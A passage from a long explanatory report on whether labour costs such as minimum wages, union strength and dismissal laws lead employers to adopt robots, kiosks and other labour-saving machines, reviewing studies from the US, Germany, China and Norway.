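The braceros were back in Mexico by the time growers bought most of the harvesters. Schmitz and Seckler (1970), in *Mechanized Agriculture and Social Welfare*, estimated that the money spent developing the harvester brought society a gross return of about 1,000%, and that the return would still have been high if displaced pickers had been compensated for their lost wages. The Americans who picked tomatoes neither asked for compensation nor got any, because they had no union. Only a few years earlier, Pacific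 longshoremen had negotiated a fund of $29 million in exchange for giving up their work rules.

A union might also have had some power over the use of the new machines. Twelve people rode on each early harvester to sort the fruit, according to Choices (2012), a magazine on farm economics. If they had stopped work mid-harvest, the crop would have rotted in the field, and this risk could have made growers more cautious about buying the machines.

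Tomato growers did have some fear of unions, though. Growers had used imported workers to break strikes, and a series of farm strikes reached the tomato harvest in 1960 and 1961. Runsten and LeVeen argue that this led growers to expect labour struggles as well as higher wages when the programme ended. Growers may therefore have rushed to buy machines partly because they expected strikes, so the tomato case does not measure the effect of labour scarcity alone.

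Opposition to the harvester came eventually. *Contradictory Impacts* (2021), a history of the machine by The Henry Ford museum, reports that the number of tomato farmers had fallen 82% by 1971 as large growers took over the crop. In 1979 a group of small farmers and farm workers sued the University of California for spending public money on research that put people out of work and helped only large producers. By then machines had been picking practically the whole crop for nine years.

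## Minimum wages, robots and ordering kiosks

A minimum wage is the most familiar labour-cost mandate, meaning a law that makes employing people more expensive. Unlike the end of the Bracero programme, it does not remove the workers. It can also rise without a strike, so if employers respond by buying machines, they are probably reacting to the cost of labour rather than the fear of losing it.

American states set their own minimum wages and raise them at different times, so economists can compare states to study the effects. The results so far differ between factories and restaurants.

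### Robots on either side of a state border

Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots*, linked confidential Census Bureau data on American manufacturers to records of robot imports from 1992 to 2021. Their sample included about 240,000 single-plant firms (Lichtenberg 2026, *Top AI economist who found ‘significant and disproportionate impact’ on entry-level jobs*). They counted a firm as adopting robots when it began importing them from Japan, Germany or Switzerland. A 10% rise in the minimum wage raised the likelihood of adoption by about 8% relative to the average.

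The 8% is a relative increase in a small adoption rate, not a rise of 8 percentage points. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 plants would adopt robots at the old minimum wage. After a 10% rise in the minimum wage, 108 would. Two groups of 10,000 plants with the same minimum wage would often differ by more than eight adopters by chance, so detecting an effect of this size takes a very large sample.

States with high minimum wages, such as California, differ from states with low ones, such as Mississippi, in their industries, land prices and other things that might affect how many robots firms buy, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared firms in neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border. In 2021, for example, the minimum wage was $12 an hour in New Jersey and $7.25 across the Delaware River in Pennsylvania. Firms on both sides can hire from the same towns and use the same suppliers,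 so if the New Jersey firms buy more robots, the wage law is a plausible reason. Dube, Lester and Reich made this kind of comparison well known in a 2010 study of minimum wages and jobs.

The border comparison gave an estimate of 8.4%, close to the result for states as a whole. If high-wage states had bought more robots only because their economies differed, the effect should have been smaller in the comparison between neighbours.

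Places on either side of a state border can still have very different laws. Thomas Holmes used state borders in 1998 to study how state policies in general affect where factories locate, but using them to isolate the effect of the minimum wage is harder. A state that raises its minimum wage may change its taxes or business subsidies in the same years, and a border comparison would attribute the effects of all these changes to the wage. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for some of the obvious alternative explanations, but not all, by allowing for each firm's size, age and industry, and for right-to-work laws, which stop unions from making the workers they represent pay fees.

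Firms can also choose which state to open in. If manufacturers that depend on cheap labour open in Pennsylvania to avoid New Jersey's higher minimum wage, the factories left in New Jersey will be those better suited to robots. New Jersey's adoption rate would then be higher even if the minimum wage had not led any factory there to buy robots sooner. The comparison could also understate the effect of the minimum wage, because a Pennsylvania factory that loses workers to better-paid jobs in New Jersey may have to raise its own pay, and may then buy robots itself.

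Import records miss some robot adopters, because a firm that buys a Japanese robot from an American distributor does not appear as an importer. If distributors sell the same share of robots on both sides of a border, the records miss the same share of adopters on each side, and the percentage difference in adoption is unaffected. But the distributors' share may differ across the border. Brynjolfsson, Buffington and colleagues (2023), in *The Characteristics and Geographic Distribution of Robot Hubs in U.S. Manufacturing Establishments*, found that robots cluster in places with integrators, the companies that install robots for other firms. A factory near an integrator presumably has less reason to import a robot itself.

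The size of the effect is also a little surprising. Most American factory workers earn well above the minimum wage, so raising it by 10% adds far less than 10% to a typical plant's wage bill, and an 8% increase in adoption is a large response. Employers often also raise pay for workers just above the minimum, and the effect may come mostly from plants with many low-paid workers, but a smaller effect would still be easier to believe.

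#### What the robots did to jobs

Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not measure what happened to workers after the robots arrived. *The cause and consequence of robot adoption in China* (Freeman, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies Chinese firms between 2001 and 2012, and an earlier version reports that employment rose at firms that adopted robots. This is weak evidence about the total number of jobs, because a growing firm may take customers from rivals, which then lay people off.

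Robert Seamans, who co-wrote the American study, told NYU Stern that it "does not imply that minimum wages are inherently harmful". He thinks it strengthens the case for retraining. That seems fair, since a study that measures only the effect on robot purchases cannot show whether workers as a whole gained or lost.

The sample also leaves out companies with several plants, which tend to be larger and can move work between states. Robots are concentrated in large plants, at least in Germany, where 5% of the plants with robots had just over half of all robots in 2018. So the American estimate is mainly about whether smaller firms start using robots, and much less about how many robots American industry has.

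### Germany and China

Germany introduced its first national minimum wage, €8.50 an hour, in January 2015. Because the law applied nationwide, researchers could not compare plants across a border. Deng, Plümpe and Stegmaier (2023), in *Robot Adoption at German Plants*, instead used a survey that had asked plants whether they raised wages because of the law. They checked which plants without robots in 2014 had them by 2018. Asking plants directly avoids the problem of distributors.

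In *Labor costs and the adoption of robots in China*, Fan, Hu and Tang (2021) compared neighbouring cities on opposite sides of provincial borders. Like the American researchers, they identified robots from customs records. Most of China's robots were imported at the time.

| Where and when | Comparison | Effect on robot adoption |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1992–2021 | Firms in neighbouring counties across a state border | Up 8.4% for a 10% rise in the minimum wage |
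| China, 2004–07 | Firms in neighbouring cities across a provincial border | Negligible |
| China, 2008–12 | Firms in neighbouring cities across a provincial border | Up 0.11 percentage points for a 10% rise, from an average of 0.19% |
| Germany, manufacturing, 2015–18 | Plants that raised wages because of the law and plants that did not | Up 1.6 or 3.0 percentage points, depending on the controls |
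| Germany, other sectors, 2015–18 | Plants that raised wages because of the law and plants that did not | None |

The Chinese effect after 2008 is 58% of the average, about seven times the American figure. Because the average is very small, this amounts to only roughly one extra firm in 900.

The change between the two Chinese periods is more informative. In 2004 robots were probably still so expensive compared with Chinese workers that a 10% rise left labour costs well below the break-even point. By 2008 wages had grown a great deal. If this is right, the effect of a minimum wage on automation depends on how close the machine already is to paying for itself, so no single number describes it.

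Fan and colleagues found stronger effects at productive firms, private firms, firms near the coast and in industries that rely on skilled labour. Freeman and colleagues instead found stronger effects in labour-intensive industries and those with much routine work. The two industry results are somewhat hard to reconcile, although an industry can be both skilled and routine, as precision assembly is.

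The German evidence is the weakest of the three. Deng and colleagues had only 1,231 manufacturing plants in their fullest comparison, and the margin of error around their 3-point estimate runs from about zero to 6 points. In an earlier version of the study, they estimated 2.7 points with somewhat more confidence. The plants that had to raise wages in 2015 had paid low wages before, and they may have differed from other plants in ways that the survey did not cover. Deng and colleagues call the evidence "suggestive".

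Lichtenberg describes a study which found that medium and large firms in Turkey also used more robots after the minimum wage rose by 33.5% in 2016. Evidence from four countries with different labour laws and different data now points in the same direction, so it is fairly likely that minimum wages lead factories to adopt robots.

A rough calculation suggests that an ordinary rise in the minimum wage brings robot adoption forward by months rather than decades. The share of German manufacturing plants with robots rose from 5.2% to 8.2% between 2014 and 2018, or about 12% a year. If a 10% rise in the minimum wage eventually left 8% more plants with robots, and adoption was growing at the German pace, the country would reach a given number of robot-using plants about eight months earlier. This calculation combines figures from two countries.

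### Jobs that a machine could do

Before researchers had good data on robots, they looked for signs of automation in employment figures. In *People Versus Machines*, Lordan and Neumark (2017) used American census data from 1980 to 2015 to study "automatable" jobs, those made up largely of routine tasks. They found that low-skilled workers became less likely to hold such jobs when the minimum wage rose. In a summary for the Cato Institute, they gave the example of supermarkets replacing cashiers with self-service checkouts, and noted that firms may also hire people to look after the new machines.

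The average minimum wage over the period was $6.77 an hour, and Axios reported that Lordan and Neumark were examining the effect of a $1 increase. The effect of a $15 or $20 minimum might be much larger.

But Lordan and Neumark counted workers, not machines. A supermarket that employs fewer cashiers after a wage rise may have bought self-service checkouts, or it may have closed some tills and let the queues grow. A factory may have moved its assembly line to Mexico. Their data can't distinguish between these causes. The study is therefore better evidence that minimum wages reduced a certain kind of job than that machines took over the work. Newer research on robots provides some of the missing evidence.

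Minimum wages may affect invention too. Another brief from the Cato Institute describes a study of federal and state increases between 1987 and 2017. The more the minimum wage rose in a state, the more its firms' applications for automation patents grew from the two years before the increase to the two years after. Applications for other patents did not increase. This result fits Hicks's idea of induced innovation, but the study assigns each patent to the state where the firm has its headquarters. A company based in Seattle may employ most of its low-paid workers in Texas, where Washington's minimum wage does not apply.

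### Touch screens at McDonald's

Almost every McDonald's in the United States makes the same food by following the same manual. Ashenfelter and Jurajda (2021), in *Wages, Minimum Wages, and Price Pass-Through*, made use of this uniformity by surveying the restaurants by telephone every year from 2016 to 2020. They reached between 71% and 80% of the restaurants and asked each one what it paid an ordinary crew member and what it charged for a Big Mac. From 2017 they also asked whether customers could order on a touch screen. The Journal of Labor Economics published the study in 2022.

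These years were well suited to testing whether minimum wages lead employers to automate. States and cities raised their minimum wages often, and the share of McDonald's restaurants with touch-screen ordering rose from 20% in 2017 to 73% in 2020. Taking orders is also a routine mental task, which should make it easy to automate. Ashenfelter and Jurajda cite research by Aaronson and Phelan, who found that minimum wages mainly put jobs made up of such tasks at risk.

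Restaurants did not install kiosks sooner where the minimum wage had gone up, which they should have done if expensive labour was the reason for the kiosks. In the yearly data, a 10% rise in the minimum wage went with a chance of getting kiosks that year that was about 1.7 percentage points lower. That result came from franchised restaurants and is not very precise, so it is probably unwise to conclude that minimum wages delay kiosks.

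Four years may be too short to capture investment decisions, so Ashenfelter and Jurajda also compared 2010, when they assumed that no restaurant had kiosks, with 2020. Over the decade, the effect of a 10% rise was almost exactly zero, with a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points either way. An effect proportionally as large as the one for American robots would have been nearly 6 points. The data rule that out, at least as a difference between McDonald's restaurants.

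McDonald's gave other reasons for the kiosks. Reason reported a spokesperson's statement that customers tended to place larger orders on them. The spokesperson also said that restaurants were moving some staff to table service. The survey results fit what McDonald's said, although a company that is replacing its workers has an obvious motive to give another explanation.

### California's $20 wage

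In September 2023 California passed a law raising the minimum wage at large fast-food chains to $20 an hour. It took effect in April 2024, when the minimum for most other workers in the state was $16. A 25% jump in one industry should be a better test than the small increases most states make.

Economists still disagree about how California's $20 fast-food minimum wage affected jobs. Fortune (2026) reported that Michael Reich of the University of California, Berkeley, found no fall in employment. Dube (2026), in *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage*, also puts the effect near zero, although his estimates range from a 2.9% fall in employment to a 2.6% increase for each 10% rise in pay. *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage* (2025) estimates that employment fell by about 3.5% after two years. According to Northeastern University (2026), Pandit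 found an 8% fall in staffing, using the locations of mobile phones that stayed in a restaurant for at least four hours.

Pandit's method cannot separate job losses from cuts in weekly hours. In his figures, the fall also starts after the law passed but months before the new wage took effect. Restaurants may have cut shifts in advance, or fast-food business may have been getting worse for other reasons.

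None of these figures shows whether machines replaced workers, because restaurants that cut shifts by 8% may have either bought kiosks or closed an hour earlier.

The most direct claim about machines comes from a report by Stephen Owen, an economics lecturer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and a team of undergraduates. They visited more than 100 restaurants in Santa Cruz and the Central Valley. They interviewed owners and managers and reviewed their financial and hiring records, according to The Washington Times (2026). The team concluded that the law had sped up automation. An opinion column in CalMatters (2026) lists order kiosks, mobile apps and AI systems that take drive-through orders.

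According to Stocktonia (2026), Reich complained that the team had not tried to check the owners' "motivated responses" by interviewing workers. His objection is reasonable, since many of these owners opposed the law. A more basic problem is that interviews in California cannot show how quickly restaurants in Nevada or Texas were installing the same machines. McDonald's had kiosks in most of its American restaurants four years before the $20 wage took effect.

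Companies that sell kiosks told Food On Demand in 2024 that demand was growing across the country but was highest in California. An executive at Square, which had just launched its own kiosk, said restaurants wanted them mainly to control labour costs. Sellers benefit from giving this impression, and California might well have topped the list without the law because it has more restaurants than any other state. Still, these companies know who is buying, and a 25% rise in the minimum wage may plausibly have moved some orders forward when smaller rises had not.

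### Why factories and restaurants may differ

The evidence that minimum wages lead firms to automate sooner is fairly good for factories but weak for restaurants. Part of the difference is probably due to price, since ordering kiosks cost much less than factory robots. About half of the German plants with robots had at least one that cost more than €50,000, before tools and installation. At that price, many plants are almost undecided about whether to buy a robot, and a small rise in wages can be enough to make them buy one.

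Suppose a kiosk costs $5,000 a year and saves $10,000 worth of staff time where the minimum wage is low, or $15,000 worth where it is high. A restaurant should buy one at either wage. If customers also spend more at kiosks, as McDonald's said, the case for buying one is stronger and depends even less on wages. On this explanation, kiosks save labour, but the minimum wage doesn't affect when restaurants install them because they were already worth buying.

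A chain also introduces equipment across the whole country. It has to choose a supplier, write the software and fit the installation into a schedule for remodelling thousands of restaurants, so a restaurant in Ohio may get its kiosks before one in Seattle for reasons unrelated to pay. Each firm in the American robot study had only one plant and could decide for that plant alone.

The McDonald's study compares locations, so it would miss any effect minimum wages had on the chain's national decisions. In cities that had their own minimum wage by 2020, the average minimum at McDonald's locations rose from $7.90 in 2010 to $13.90 in 2020. Seeing this, executives may have expected labour to become expensive nearly everywhere and ordered kiosks for the whole chain. Minimum wages would then have brought kiosks forward in both Ohio and Seattle, and comparing the two would show no effect. The survey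 therefore cannot rule this theory out, though the statements from McDonald's count against it.

Restaurants can also raise their prices more easily than factories. When a city raises its minimum wage, every burger restaurant there faces the same law, so none loses many customers to a cheaper rival by charging more. A factory in New Jersey that raises its prices can lose customers to competitors in Pennsylvania or China. At McDonald's, a 10% rise in the minimum wage raised crew pay by about 7% and the price of a Big Mac by about 1.4%, or 7 cents on a $5 burger. Ashenfelter and Jurajda calculate that the price increase covered most or all of the extra cost.

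The same thing happened in California, though economists disagree about how much prices rose. Reich puts the increase at about 1.5%. According to Truthout, he found that an 11% average raise added only about 3% to restaurants' costs, and that customers paid half of that. *The Effects of California's $20 Fast Food Minimum Wage on Prices* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found a rise of 3.3% to 3.6%. However, that figure covers all food eaten away from home, including at restaurants the law doesn't cover.

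However, even if an owner can remove the threat to the business by raising prices, a kiosk that is cheaper than a cashier would still increase profits. The ability to raise prices therefore explains less than it first seems to. It would matter mainly if Rosenberg was right that owners search hardest for savings when they are under pressure.

Higher pay can also reduce staff turnover. Dube found that far fewer fast-food workers left their jobs after California's raise. A restaurant that keeps its staff spends less on hiring and training, which offsets part of the higher wage and weakens the case for a machine. Factories would save money this way too, but the saving is probably larger in fast food, where workers leave so often.

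McDonald's is also an unusual restaurant business. An independent restaurant buys its own kiosks when it chooses, without a head office to negotiate a discount. It is more like a small factory considering its first robot, so a minimum wage is more likely to affect when it buys kiosks than when a McDonald's does.

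## Union strength and investment in robots

A union, like a minimum wage, can make labour more expensive, but it can also stop production and bargain over how the employer uses machines, so its effect on automation is harder to predict than a minimum wage's. In Presidente's model, firms facing strong workers buy more robots and less of the equipment that needs workers to run it, because workers can demand concessions from a firm once it has sunk money into that equipment.

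Several studies bear on this prediction, but they measure different things. Some count robots, while others count routine jobs, patents or closed plants.

### Countries that favour labour have more robots

Presidente compared 53 countries between 1993 and 2013, using four measures of how far their institutions favoured labour. These were constitutional protection of labour rights, the legal strength of employee representation, the share of workers in unions and the share covered by union agreements. Countries that scored higher in 1994 generally added more robots per worker over the next two decades. The four measures explained up to a third of the differences between countries, almost as much as population ageing did.

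Presidente calculates that countries with strong employee representation use twice the average number of robots per worker. That figure compares the highest possible representation score with a score of zero, and few countries are close to either. In the 2020 version of the paper, Presidente estimates that a more typical difference of one standard deviation was associated with about 0.2 more robots per thousand workers after 18 years, which is still large compared with the 2013 average of 0.45.

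Countries with strong unions also differ from others in their schools, taxes and industries, any of which might affect how many robots firms buy. Presidente therefore also compared 18 industries in 35 mostly rich countries. If firms buy robots to escape hold-up, labour-friendly institutions should increase robot purchases most in industries where firms cannot resell their equipment. To identify these industries, Presidente used the share of equipment that American firms in each industry bought second-hand in 1994. Construction firms bought a large share second-hand, because vehicles and general-purpose machines are easy to resell. Carmakers bought very little second-hand equipment, because a press that stamps car bodies is useless to almost anyone else.

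Labour-friendly institutions were more strongly linked to robot investment in industries with high sunk costs. On three of the four measures, the extra effect in these industries was 0.2 to 0.4 new robots per thousand workers a year, compared with an average of about 0.5. Union membership had no such effect, except when Presidente measured sunk costs differently.

Total investment showed the opposite pattern, as the model predicts. In industries with high sunk costs, investment per worker was about a quarter lower where the constitution protected labour rights. Robots are too small a part of total investment to affect this result much.

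The industry results fit the hold-up argument well, but they may depend heavily on carmakers, which have some of the highest sunk costs and almost half of the robots in these countries. The car industry had 5 robots per thousand workers in Ireland and about 100 in Belgium, France, Japan and South Korea. Union agreements cover nearly all workers in France but well under a fifth in Japan, so a country can have a highly automated car industry without strong unions.

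Presidente also divided each year's new robots by that year's number of employees, so job losses in industries with strong unions could account for part of the result.

Presidente warns that the evidence "does not necessarily have a causal interpretation", partly because industry-level figures hide differences between firms. The abstract of the 2020 version suggested that giving workers more bargaining power might reduce their job opportunities, but the 2022 version leaves that idea to future research.

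### A test using strikes

Presidente also tested whether strikes in particular lead firms to buy robots, using records of strikes in broad sectors such as manufacturing, mining and farming over the five years before the robot data began. If they do, the sectors that had suffered most from strikes should have bought the most robots as robots became cheaper. Robot prices were available for only a few countries, so Presidente instead used the American price of semiconductors, which tended to fall along with robot prices.

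When semiconductor prices fell by 10%, a sector where unusually many workers had gone on strike bought about 23 more robots a year than a sector with an average number of strikers. In richer countries, the difference was about 60 robots, or 14% of a sector's average annual purchases. Presidente found similar results for the number of strikes and the total number of days lost, but not for days lost per worker.

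Days lost per worker is the only one of the four measures that adjusts for sector size, and it shows no effect. Presidente suggests that these figures are unreliable because they combine data from two sources. A simpler explanation is that large sectors have more strikers and also buy more robots when prices fall. Presidente's method removes constant differences between sectors, but not a tendency for large sectors to add more robots as prices fall. The test is therefore weak evidence that strikes lead to more robots.

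### Cooperation instead of conflict

Strong unions might also lead to more robots by making them easier to introduce. *Robots and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2020) uses a 2019 survey of managers at more than 20,000 workplaces in 28 European countries. About a quarter of the workplaces had official employee representation, such as a union or a works council, which represents staff in dealings with management.

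Twelve percent of the workplaces with representation used robots, compared with 7 percent of workplaces overall. Much of this gap exists because large workplaces are more likely to have both representatives and robots. Among workplaces in the same country and industry with similar sizes, workforces and markets, those with representation were 1.4 percentage points more likely to use robots, which is about a fifth of the average rate. They were also more likely to use software to analyse data.

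Belloc and colleagues then tested possible reasons for the difference. It stayed the same when they allowed for recent strikes, which suggests that conflict was not the reason. It also changed little when they allowed for employees' influence over dismissals, but it shrank to between 0.3 and 0.9 points when they allowed for influence over training, the organisation of work or working hours. They suggest that representatives who can negotiate retraining and new shifts make their colleagues less hostile to robots and help the firm get more out of the robots.

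Higher pay does not seem to explain the difference either. Representation was associated with more robots mainly where unions and employers set wages for a whole industry or country, which leaves local representatives less influence over pay. But the survey had no data on wages, so Belloc and colleagues could not test this directly.

Their evidence against conflict is weaker than it looks. The survey asked whether a workplace used robots in 2019, not when it had bought them, and it asked only about strikes in the previous three years. A factory that bought robots in 2010 because of a strike in 2009 would count as having robots but no strike. The estimated effect of a strike is also imprecise, with a margin of error of about 5 points either way. Managers might also start consulting workers about training because they have installed robots, in which case the robots would have led to the workers'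 influence.

To isolate the effect of representation, Belloc and colleagues also used the fact that workplaces under an industry-wide or national wage agreement are more likely to have representatives. This raised the estimate from 1.4 points to about 15, with a margin of error as large as the estimate. The method also assumes that such agreements affect robot use only through local representatives, which is doubtful because the agreements can also raise wages.

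The two explanations are compatible. Expensive or unpredictable labour may give a firm a reason to want robots, and cooperative representatives may make them easier to install. The American coal miners' union both demanded high wages and welcomed the machines.

### Norway's tax break for union members

Workers may join a union because their employer is doing well or because they fear for their jobs, so it is hard to separate a union's effects from the reasons workers joined. A change in Norwegian tax law offers a way to separate the two. Between 2002 and 2010, Norway quadrupled the maximum union dues that workers could deduct from their taxable income, according to *How Do Firms Respond to Unions?* (Dodini, Stansbury and Willén, 2023).

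Suppose the limit on deductible dues rose from 1,000 to 4,000 kroner. A worker who paid 1,000 kroner in dues would gain nothing, but one who paid 4,000 could deduct another 3,000. Membership therefore became cheaper mainly at firms whose workers paid high dues. If membership also rose more at those firms, the extra increase probably had nothing to do with plans to automate.

In *Trade Unions and the Process of Technological Change*, Kostøl and Svarstad (2023) used changes in these tax rules to study Norwegian workplaces from 2000 to 2014. They classified workers as routine or non-routine by how likely machines were to replace them. Unions raised routine workers' pay relative to that of non-routine workers. Because routine workers usually earn less, this narrowed the pay gap within a workplace.

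Employers then wanted fewer routine workers relative to non-routine ones. Suppose a clerk earns 400,000 kroner a year and the technician who would look after a new program earns 600,000. If a union agreement raises the clerk's pay to 450,000 and leaves the technician's unchanged, replacing the clerk saves an extra 50,000 kroner a year, while running the program costs the same.

But unions also affected the mix of jobs apart from their effect on pay. Kostøl and Svarstad say this gives some support to theories that a union can make an employer keep more workers than it would choose at the agreed wage. A union may therefore both give an employer a reason to automate a job and resist the loss of that job.

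*Trade unions contribute to technological change in the workplace*, the Norwegian research institute Fafo's summary of the study, says that narrower pay gaps speed up technological change. This is plausible, but the study measured the mix of occupations, not the number of machines, and outsourcing can also change that mix.

Kostøl expects the effect to vary. In Norwegian SciTech News' *Trade unions can contribute to productivity and technological development* (2024), he says that unions affect technology by narrowing pay gaps and through their local representatives' cooperation with management, and that these effects can reinforce or offset each other, depending on the industry. In separate research, he and Svarstad found that high union membership raised productivity at firms with a collective agreement but could lower it at firms without one. He thinks workers often join in the hope of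 getting an agreement and become discontented if they fail.

#### Manufacturers that hired more people

Dodini and colleagues used the same tax change to study whole firms. When the share of workers in the union rose by one percentage point at the average manufacturer, pay per worker and employment each rose by about 1%, and spending on capital rose by about 0.9%. If the manufacturer had been replacing workers with machines, capital should have risen much faster than employment.

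Dodini and colleagues explain why a firm might hire more people when they become more expensive. Many manufacturers have few local competitors for workers. Such a firm can keep wages low by hiring fewer people than it could profitably employ, because attracting more would mean paying everyone more. If a union sets a higher wage, the firm can no longer save money by limiting hiring in this way. Manufacturers also passed the extra cost on to customers, and larger, more unionised firms took business from smaller ones. In the private sector as a whole, where firms had less power over wages and prices, employment fell at the average firm.

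These results do not necessarily contradict Kostøl and Svarstad's. A factory can grow while it replaces machine operators with technicians, and its capital spending includes buildings and vehicles as well as robots. But the results make it unlikely that stronger unions led Norwegian manufacturers to replace workers in general.

#### Young workers may bear the cost

Unions may also affect who loses when a firm automates. Huetsch (2024), in *Technological Change and Unions*, argues that because unions make layoffs expensive, firms shrink automated occupations by hiring fewer people. This protects older workers' jobs but keeps younger workers out. Huetsch finds that labour leaves these occupations faster overall as a result, presumably because a firm that cannot easily lay people off later has a reason to stop hiring sooner.

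Data from 28 democracies between 1998 and 2019 fit the first part of this argument. The economist Ive Marx and co-authors found that industrial employment fell more among young and less educated workers in countries with stronger unions. Counting only layoffs could therefore make unions seem to protect more jobs than they do.

### Fewer robots under strict dismissal law

Robots spread more slowly under strict laws against dismissal between 2006 and 2016, which *Robots and Labor Regulation* (Traverso, Vatiero and Zaninotto, 2022) attributes to the risk of investing when a firm cannot easily cut its workforce. Presidente's hold-up argument suggests instead that these laws, like strong unions, should encourage investment in robots, because workers who are hard to dismiss can bargain harder.

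The effect was weaker in capital-intensive industries and disappeared in the most capital-intensive ones. This partly supports Presidente, since a few workers who are hard to dismiss can do the most damage by stopping an expensive plant. Strict laws may therefore discourage investment in robots in general but give firms in capital-intensive industries a reason to buy them.

Two details make the explanation more convincing. Only laws that limited an employer's ability to dismiss workers, not rules about procedure, had a clear link with robots. The offsetting effect in capital-intensive industries was also larger after 2011. Traverso and colleagues suggest that robots had become better at replacing workers by then. If so, strict dismissal laws could eventually be associated with more robots instead of fewer.

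Traverso and colleagues also avoided the problem of shrinking workforces by dividing the number of robots in both years by employment in 2006. But the laws hardly changed over the decade, so the result depends on differences between only 19 countries. The study also doesn't directly contradict Presidente's findings on unions, because a dismissal law makes workers more expensive to replace as well as to keep.

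### American employers that avoided their unions

An employer may not need robots to escape a union. Between 2011 and 2021, Boeing moved all production of its 787 airliner from a unionised plant in Washington state to a non-union plant in South Carolina. In *Unionization, Employer Opposition, and Establishment Closure*, Wang and Young (2024) used about 27,000 American union elections held between 1981 and 2005 to study how often such moves happen.

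In these elections, workers vote on whether a union should represent them. Wang and Young compared workplaces where the union won with workplaces where it lost, excluding landslides. Adjusted for other workplace characteristics, employment had grown at similar rates in both groups for up to ten years before the vote, so the election result is a reasonable explanation for much of the later difference between them.

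About 82% of workplaces would normally have survived for five years after a union election. A union victory lowered that share by 4 percentage points, which increased closures by about a fifth. In manufacturing, it lowered the ten-year survival rate by 8 percentage points, while the effects in service industries were small.

Higher wages do not seem to explain the closures. Other studies have found little evidence that a union election win raises pay much. The least productive plants were also not the most likely to close, although they should have been if higher costs had been driving plants out of business.

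Ownership made more difference. A union victory reduced ten-year survival by 12 percentage points among factories whose owners had other plants, compared with 3 points among factories whose owners had none. After a union won, employment also grew faster at the owner's other plants in the same industry, although this difference had faded after five years. Closures were also more common when the election had been long delayed. Wang and Young take long delays as a sign of a hostile employer, but the employer may have been hostile because it expected the union to be expensive.

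The study did not measure automation. Some surviving factories may have bought robots, and some growing plants may have been more automated than the ones they replaced.

The closures may help explain why the United States had fewer robots per manufacturing worker in 2013 than most other rich countries. An American company can often avoid a union by moving production to another state. In France and Italy, union agreements cover almost all workers, so a company can't avoid them by moving within the country and has more reason to consider robots or a move abroad. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly.

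### Patents and new products

*Union Effects on Product and Technological Innovation* (Bryson and Dale-Olsen, 2021) cites a study by Bradley, Kim and Tian (2017), which found that American firms produced fewer and lower-quality patents after a union won an election. Firms also moved research away from states where unions had succeeded. This study and the British evidence that strikes encouraged textile patents could both be right, because they measure different things. A strike may lead outside engineers to invent machines for an industry, while a firm with a new union may cut its own research because it expects the union to claim part of the profits.

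Bradley, Kim and Tian compare firms where unions narrowly won elections with firms where they narrowly lost, which works well if chance decides close votes. Wang and Young avoid relying on very close elections because there is evidence that unions or employers can manipulate the results. If so, firms where the union narrowly won may already have differed from those where it narrowly lost.

Fewer patents also do not necessarily mean less automation, because many patents are for new products. Bryson and Dale-Olsen explain that a labour-saving machine may pay for higher wages but reduces the number of jobs, while a successful new product can increase both wages and jobs. A union that cares about jobs should therefore welcome new products and be more cautious about new machines, though it may accept a machine if a new product comes with it.

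Unions can act on these preferences by making a change easier or harder to carry out. Bryson and Dale-Olsen used surveys of British and Norwegian workplaces to see whether unions do this. Where unions bargained locally, employers were more likely to introduce new products, alone or together with new technology.

To separate cause from effect, they relied on whether an employer belonged to an employers' organisation. They assumed that membership makes bargaining more likely but does not itself affect innovation. This assumption may be wrong if better-managed firms are more likely both to join and to develop new products. Still, the result suggests that employers may respond to a union by changing their products rather than their production methods.

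### How the studies compare

| Study | What it compared | What it measured | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidente | 53 countries, and industries in 35 of the richer ones | Robots per worker | More robots where institutions favour labour | Countries differ in many other ways |
| Belloc and colleagues | European workplaces with and without representation | Whether a workplace used robots | Slightly more likely with representation | No data on wages or on when firms bought robots |
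| Kostøl and Svarstad | Norwegian workplaces, using tax changes | Mix of routine and other jobs | Higher relative pay reduced demand for routine workers, but unions also affected the mix directly | Did not count machines |
| Dodini and colleagues | Norwegian firms, using the same tax changes | Employment and capital | Both rose at manufacturers | Capital includes much more than robots |
| Traverso and colleagues | Industries in 19 countries | Robots per worker employed in 2006 | Fewer robots under strict dismissal law, except in the most capital-intensive industries | Few countries, whose laws hardly changed |
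| Bradley, Kim and Tian | American firms after close union elections | Patents | Fewer and of lower quality after a union victory | Close results may not be random |
| Wang and Young | American workplaces where unions won or lost | Employment and survival | Both fell after a union victory | Did not measure automation |
| Bryson and Dale-Olsen | British and Norwegian workplaces | New products and technology | More new products with local bargaining | Employers who join organisations may be more innovative anyway |

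The studies with the best causal evidence used Norwegian tax changes or American elections, but did not count robots. The three studies that counted robots compared countries or workplaces that may have differed in other ways. It is therefore still uncertain whether unions lead firms to buy robots sooner, though findings by Presidente and by Belloc and colleagues make it fairly plausible, at least in Europe.

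### Robots can also weaken unions

Robots may also affect the strength of unions. Presidente notes that an employer who can easily automate can threaten to replace workers who join a union. The most automated industries would then tend to have weak unions, which would hide some of the effect of strong unions on investment in robots.

Automation can also weaken unions without any threats. In a model by the economists Föll and Hartmann, technology takes over routine jobs, most of them in the middle of the pay scale. Employers then want more workers at the top and bottom, which weakens the union's bargaining position and makes a union agreement less attractive to workers. Traverso and colleagues add that if robots widen the productivity gap between skilled and routine workers, the two groups may find it harder to act together.

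Workers may also join a union because they expect robots, which would make the link look stronger than it is. To deal with both problems, Presidente predicted union strength from whether a country has civil law, like France, or common law, like England. Union membership tends to be higher in civil-law countries and has fallen more slowly there. These legal traditions date from around the 12th century, so robots cannot have influenced them. With this method, the estimated effect of unions on investment in robots was larger, as one would expect if robots had been weakening unions.

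But legal traditions may affect investment in robots in other ways, for example by giving investors more or less protection. Presidente adjusted for several of these differences but acknowledged that the method could not remove every source of error.

The timing of a survey can also mislead. According to Traverso and colleagues, General Motors and Fiat invested heavily in automation in the 1980s to weaken shop stewards, the union's representatives on the factory floor, and ended up automating too much. If a company succeeded in weakening its union this way, and membership collapsed a few years after the robots arrived, a survey taken then would show many robots and a weak union. The factory would look like evidence that strong unions do not lead to robots.

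## Hyundai's 2026 strikes and humanoid robots

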